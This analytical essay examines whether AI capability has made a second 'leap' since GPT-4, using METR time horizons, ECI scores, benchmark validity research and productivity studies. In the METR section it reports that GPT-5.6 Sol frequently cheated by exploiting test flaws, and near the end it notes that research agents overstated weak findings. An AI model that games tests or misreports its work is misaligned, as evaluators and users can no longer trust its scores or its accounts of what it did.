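METR currently estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is about a 205-fold increase. This second gain looks larger than the first, and it took just under three years rather than about four.

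However, the two gains were measured on different sets of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 228. GPT-4's measured horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR did not measure GPT-2 or GPT-3 again, because running them would have required considerable changes to its harness. The last column below therefore combines their old horizons with the new one for GPT-4.

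| Step | Gain on the original tasks | Gain with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 160-fold | 105-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 23-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 61-fold |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 54-fold | 91-fold |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 205-fold |

Changing the tasks reverses the comparison of GPT generations, even though the models are the same. The step to GPT-4 was larger than the step to GPT-5 on the original tasks, but is less than half as large on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and it considers the new set better overall.

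The longer comparison depends just as much on the choice of tasks. METR has no result for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original tasks, but the gains for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were smaller on those tasks by factors of 2.4 and 1.7. If the gain for Claude Opus 4.6 were smaller by similar factors, it would be between 85-fold and 120-fold over GPT-4, somewhat less than the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore completed a second leap of that size on the new tasks, but may not have done so on the original ones.

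Kwa and colleagues trust the overall trend more than any single horizon, because a batch of unusually hard tasks lowers every model's result. This reasoning works better for models with similar horizons than for GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6, because tasks of a few seconds largely determine GPT-2's horizon and tasks of several hours determine Claude Opus 4.6's. An error in one group of tasks does not cancel an error in the other. Success rates also jump where the very short tasks end and the longer ones begin, which suggests that the two groups don't form one smooth scale.

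GPT-2's measurement is especially imprecise, with an interval from zero to 0.13 minutes, or about 8 seconds. A horizon of 8 seconds would make the leap to GPT-4 on the original tasks only about 40-fold, while a horizon near zero would make it almost unlimited.

### Where the measurements run out

At the other end of the scale, METR has too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of these, and the lengths of the others are estimates. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

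Critics had raised similar problems for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar work, even unintentionally. Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, says that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, but acknowledges that the trend over several years is visible. Comparing two leaps depends mainly on that trend. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), agreed that many people overstate its precision.

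The statistical model adds some uncertainty too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. Correcting it in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Errors of this size hardly affect the comparison, since even if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by another 20%, it would still be about 165 times GPT-4's.

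How testers treat cheating has a much larger effect. A model cheats when it gets a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR normally counts this as a failure, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the rule determined its result. METR (2026) published three estimates in June:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Gain over GPT-4's 3.5 minutes |
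|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 194-fold |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 1,200-fold |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – | Over 4,600-fold |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

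Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. As a rough check, the formula of Ho and colleagues converts GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score of 161 into a time horizon of about 17 hours, much closer to the lowest estimate than to the highest. But they fitted the formula to weaker models, so it may not hold for horizons this long.

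### Had a second leap happened by 2026?

Measured by time horizon, a second leap had probably happened by September. Claude Opus 4.6 qualifies on one set of tasks but not the other, but by then it was no longer one of the best models. GPT-6 Astra scores 11 or 12 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI. By Ho and colleagues' formula, its horizon should be five or six times as long, which would be enough for a second leap on either set of tasks. Only a direct measurement could confirm this, and METR's current tasks are too short to provide one. By September, the largest training run with a published estimate had used 25 times GPT-4's compute, so a leap of this size did not require another 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

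The ECI doesn't go back to GPT-2, so it can't be used to directly compare the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 with the advance since. When Epoch AI tried to extend the index, only two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores, so Epoch started its analysis in December 2021. Indirect estimates of the first leap disagree. Converting the growth in time horizon from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into ECI points gives about 32 points, less than the 41 points gained since GPT-4. Using Meta's OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model of about GPT-2's size, as a stand-in for GPT-2 suggests a much larger leap of 75 points, but the model's score of 50 has an interval from 10 to 119. Depending on the estimate, the advance since GPT-4 is either larger than the first leap or little more than half of it.

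The ECI is more useful for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, scores about 105, or 21 points below GPT-4. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, so a leap comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had probably happened by August 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since added 16 or 17 points. InstructGPT's interval is wide, though, from 80 to 112, so the two steps may have differed more than these scores suggest.

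AI models have made very large gains since GPT-4 on prominent tests, including FrontierMath. But the tests prominent in each period don't establish whether these gains match the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because those two models have no common set of tests.

METR could remove some of the doubt by adapting its harness and running GPT-2 on the current tasks. Measuring the newest models would take more work, because METR would need many more tasks that take people several days and would have to pay skilled professionals to complete them.

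## What benchmark scores say about general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon each summarise a model's performance in a single number. Using either to measure a general leap assumes that a model with better scores is also better at the work the tests represent. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test of mathematical reasoning would have little construct validity if students could pass it by memorising last year's answers.

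### How benchmark makers check validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. A team of 29 specialists recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. For instance, researchers disagree on what counts as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

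Even a well-made exam can give a misleading picture of a model's ability. The American math contest AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it has no bearing on FrontierMath in particular. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never showed that it is, but readers can't assume that anyone has checked its validity.

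One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare its scores with those on other benchmarks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that scores on a reasoning test correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, but not with scores for unrelated ones, such as social intelligence. The second condition is hard to meet with language models, because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on nearly all of them.

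### The common factor

Epoch AI used rank correlations to measure how similarly different benchmarks order models. The correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for the structure behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and similar in size, so it is roughly an average of all the test scores, and Burnham called it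 general capability.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and multi-step office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were good at that but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

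Burnham considers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it raises all scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. A jump on FrontierMath would be good evidence of progress in other areas if the deep explanation is right, but it might only mean that developers had worked on mathematics if the contingent one is.

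Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. The pattern has since weakened, at least in mathematics, where Claude Fable 5 took the lead on FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026. That fits both explanations, since Anthropic may have trained its models more on mathematics or made them better in general.

Newer data show an even stronger common factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests in the same way. Among 96 model configurations with results on all twelve tests, the first principal component captured 79% of the variation. This figure may be higher than Burnham's partly because the testing was uniform, whereas his data came from a wider mix of benchmarks and he had to estimate many missing scores.

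Four of the twelve tests imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Zhu tried to predict each model's scores on these from its results on the other tests. A simple average of those results explained 77% of the variation, and splitting them into three factors raised this to 81%. So the tests of professional work rank models much as the academic ones do, although an average leaves out a little useful information. Under two other prediction methods, which fitted the data less well, the average predicted scores better than the three factors did.

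Much of the common factor may just reflect when models were released, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a leaderboard of openly available models and concluded that its dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size.

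This is a serious problem for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month. It matters less to a forecaster who wants to know whether larger and newer models improve across benchmarks, because the correlation shows that they do. The correlation doesn't show why they improve together, or whether the improvement extends to work that nobody has turned into a test.

### The case against the scores

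Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University are among the critics who doubt that benchmark scores show general capability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they object that most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve one fixed number that a program can check. The agent can try hundreds of changes and keep those that raise the number. It can't use this method to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that an approach has failed. A benchmark needs a clear task and a marking rule, so it tends to leave out the part of a job that involves working out what the task is.

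Developers also train for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Burnham notes that they are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". This isn't dishonest, and it helps customers whose work resembles the practice tasks. But it makes a high score weaker evidence about tasks outside that training.

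OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest how much scores can drop on newer problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because earlier models could have seen material about old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. GPT-6 Astra still scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second version, but no one could have predicted its 39% from its 100% on the first.

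Faulty questions and faulty marking distort scores too. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 4,428 competition problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, edited 647 and set aside 247 as unsuitable for automatic marking. Some problems referred to a missing picture. GPT-5 correctly replied to one of these that it needed the figure, and the AI judge marked the reply wrong.

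They then had a second AI judge grade the same answers from five models. Changing the judge put a different model in first place and shifted some scores on the hardest problems by up to 12 points. Experts who reviewed a sample of the disagreements found that the original judge was nearly always wrong. A weak judge can therefore hide real differences between models well before any of them nears a perfect score.

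Benchmarks outside mathematics have these problems too. Ballon and colleagues cite audits that found wrong questions or answers in MMLU and many faulty items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra on different tests

A better model would improve by a similar amount on every benchmark if scores reflected only a common factor, but on only some benchmarks if every ability were separate. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fall between these two patterns. The last column gives the gain in log-odds.

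| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 0.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.1 |
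| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Astra did better on all seven tests, but the gains range from very large to almost nothing. A model's scores can differ widely even between the two coding tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE, level with GPT-6 Astra, but only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Combined scores can also show either a clear advance or hardly any, depending on which tests they include. GPT-6 Astra is five or six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, which is four or five months of progress at the recent pace. On the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that OpenAI cites, it leads by 61.2 to 60.9.

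Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields, contrast most sharply with those on FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra is close to the maximum score on FrontierMath, but it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Some of GPT-6 Astra's misses may be errors in the answer key. But Claude Fable 5.1 matched the key on 65% of the questions, so at least 7.8 points of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall probably come from its own mistakes.

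### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it, preferably in few moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from how much information is kept between requests to the model, since playing a game takes many of them. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its previous work.

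Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness but only 35.2% in the Standard one. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 for the full test compared with $26,000, partly because the model didn't have to repeat its reasoning. Most of the 37 points it lost in the Standard harness seem to come from lost information, since it did well on nearly all the games when it could keep its reasoning.

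ARC Prize compares developers using scores from the Standard harness because it gives every model the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to what customers can use. It is arguably also fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates GPT-6 Astra's lead. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, and in a footnote reports a changed harness only for GPT-6 Astra. If Claude Opus 5 ran in the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's lead in that harness is about 33 points instead of 70.

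In the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency for longer. It calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, because the games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### What happened to programmers' output

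Programming is the best field for comparing benchmark scores with real work, because researchers have plenty of data on both. By the start of 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, had passed 70%. Between February and June of that year, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

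Earlier experiments had found productivity gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, traces the popular claim that AI makes programmers 55% faster to one experiment, in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in completed tasks in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, with larger gains for the less experienced. These results don't contradict METR's, because developers with years of experience on a project have less to gain from a tool that lacks their knowledge of it.

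METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new recruits finished 4% faster, but both results are also consistent with no effect. METR considers the trial unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

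People's estimates of how much AI helps them can differ from measured gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about this gap, gave lower answers than any other group. METR (2026) separately analyzed seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated time savings of 1.5-fold to 13-fold on those tasks, but called this a soft upper limit on the real gain.

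The largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later output. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool studied, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

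| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

The closer the measure is to a finished product, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that implies:

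output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to only 1.24, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it to 1.26. Beyond that, output can grow only if people review and release more, or if AI takes over some of that work.

Customers are another limit. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four online stores Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

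The study isn't a randomised experiment, so developers who adopt AI may differ from their matches in ways the data don't record. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. And a release may now contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. But the gap between 17.3 and 1.3 is so large that correcting for these problems probably wouldn't close it.

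### AI-written research papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do research when its success isn't measured by a number. They took the main questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, further money for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

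Both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human authors took. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These two papers were probably too weak for that inconsistency to matter, and even the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds.

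Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so they weren't simply short of time. This weakens a stronger objection, which is that the human authors had worked for months and few people could write a good paper in six days. The AI reviews had pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

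A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but the contrast with First Proof is suggestive. The research agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In First Proof, mathematicians supply an exact statement to prove, and systems using GPT-6 Astra solved most of the problems.

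### Missing ability, unreliability and slow adoption

A model with high scores can change less work than expected because it lacks an ability the work requires, because it has the ability but uses it inconsistently, or because people and companies haven't reorganised their work around the model. Only the first two are faults of the model.

Giving a model several attempts at a task helps show whether it lacks an ability or has it but uses it unreliably. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a compiled program does, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, so it could do more than 90% of the tasks it had first failed. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7%, so it still failed most of the tasks it had first missed. Outside a benchmark, somebody has to recognise which of the four attempts is right.

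Errors also add up over a long job. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step job only about two times in three. It would score very well on a test of single steps but be frustrating to use for long jobs.

The research agents' failures look more like a missing ability, since they recurred with another model and other software. ARC-AGI-3 is a reason for caution, because anyone who had seen only the Standard result would have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra couldn't understand a third of the games. Some of the research agents' problems, such as losing track of time and instructions, might also disappear in a better harness. A harness seems less likely to supply the judgement to abandon a bad research design.

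Slow adoption explains part of the gap between commits and releases. Companies need time to change how they review and ship software, and users need time to find new products. But some of this delay comes from the models' unreliability, because people review AI-written code largely to catch mistakes. If models made fewer mistakes, reviewers could approve more code with less effort, and review would delay releases less even if companies changed nothing else.

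More training compute could help models gain missing abilities and become more reliable, but it would do much less to speed up a company's approval process. A leap in capability could therefore happen on schedule and still take years to affect output.

### Checking a claimed leap

A reader who comes across a new record can learn a good deal from seven questions:

- Who ran the test? A developer can choose the settings, the best run and which results to publish. An independent test under published conditions is better evidence.
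- Which version of the test was it? Scores from before and after a repair, such as the one to FrontierMath in June 2026, don't belong on the same line of a chart.
- Which harness did each model use? If the tools, memory or time limits differed, part of the lead belongs to the software around the model.
- How much did it cost, and how many attempts did the model have? A result that takes thousands of dollars or dozens of tries may be real, but it isn't yet something that most people can use.
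- Could the developer have seen the problems? Results on held-out or newly written problems are the best check. If none exist, the score may overstate how the model will do on new work.
- How many of the questions or answers are wrong, and how good is the judge? Errors set a ceiling on the score, and gaps between models that are smaller than the error rate mean little.
- Did unrelated tests move too? A leap in general capability should also appear in subjects the developer didn't emphasise, and preferably in finished work. If only one family of tests moved, the model has probably improved mainly at that kind of task.
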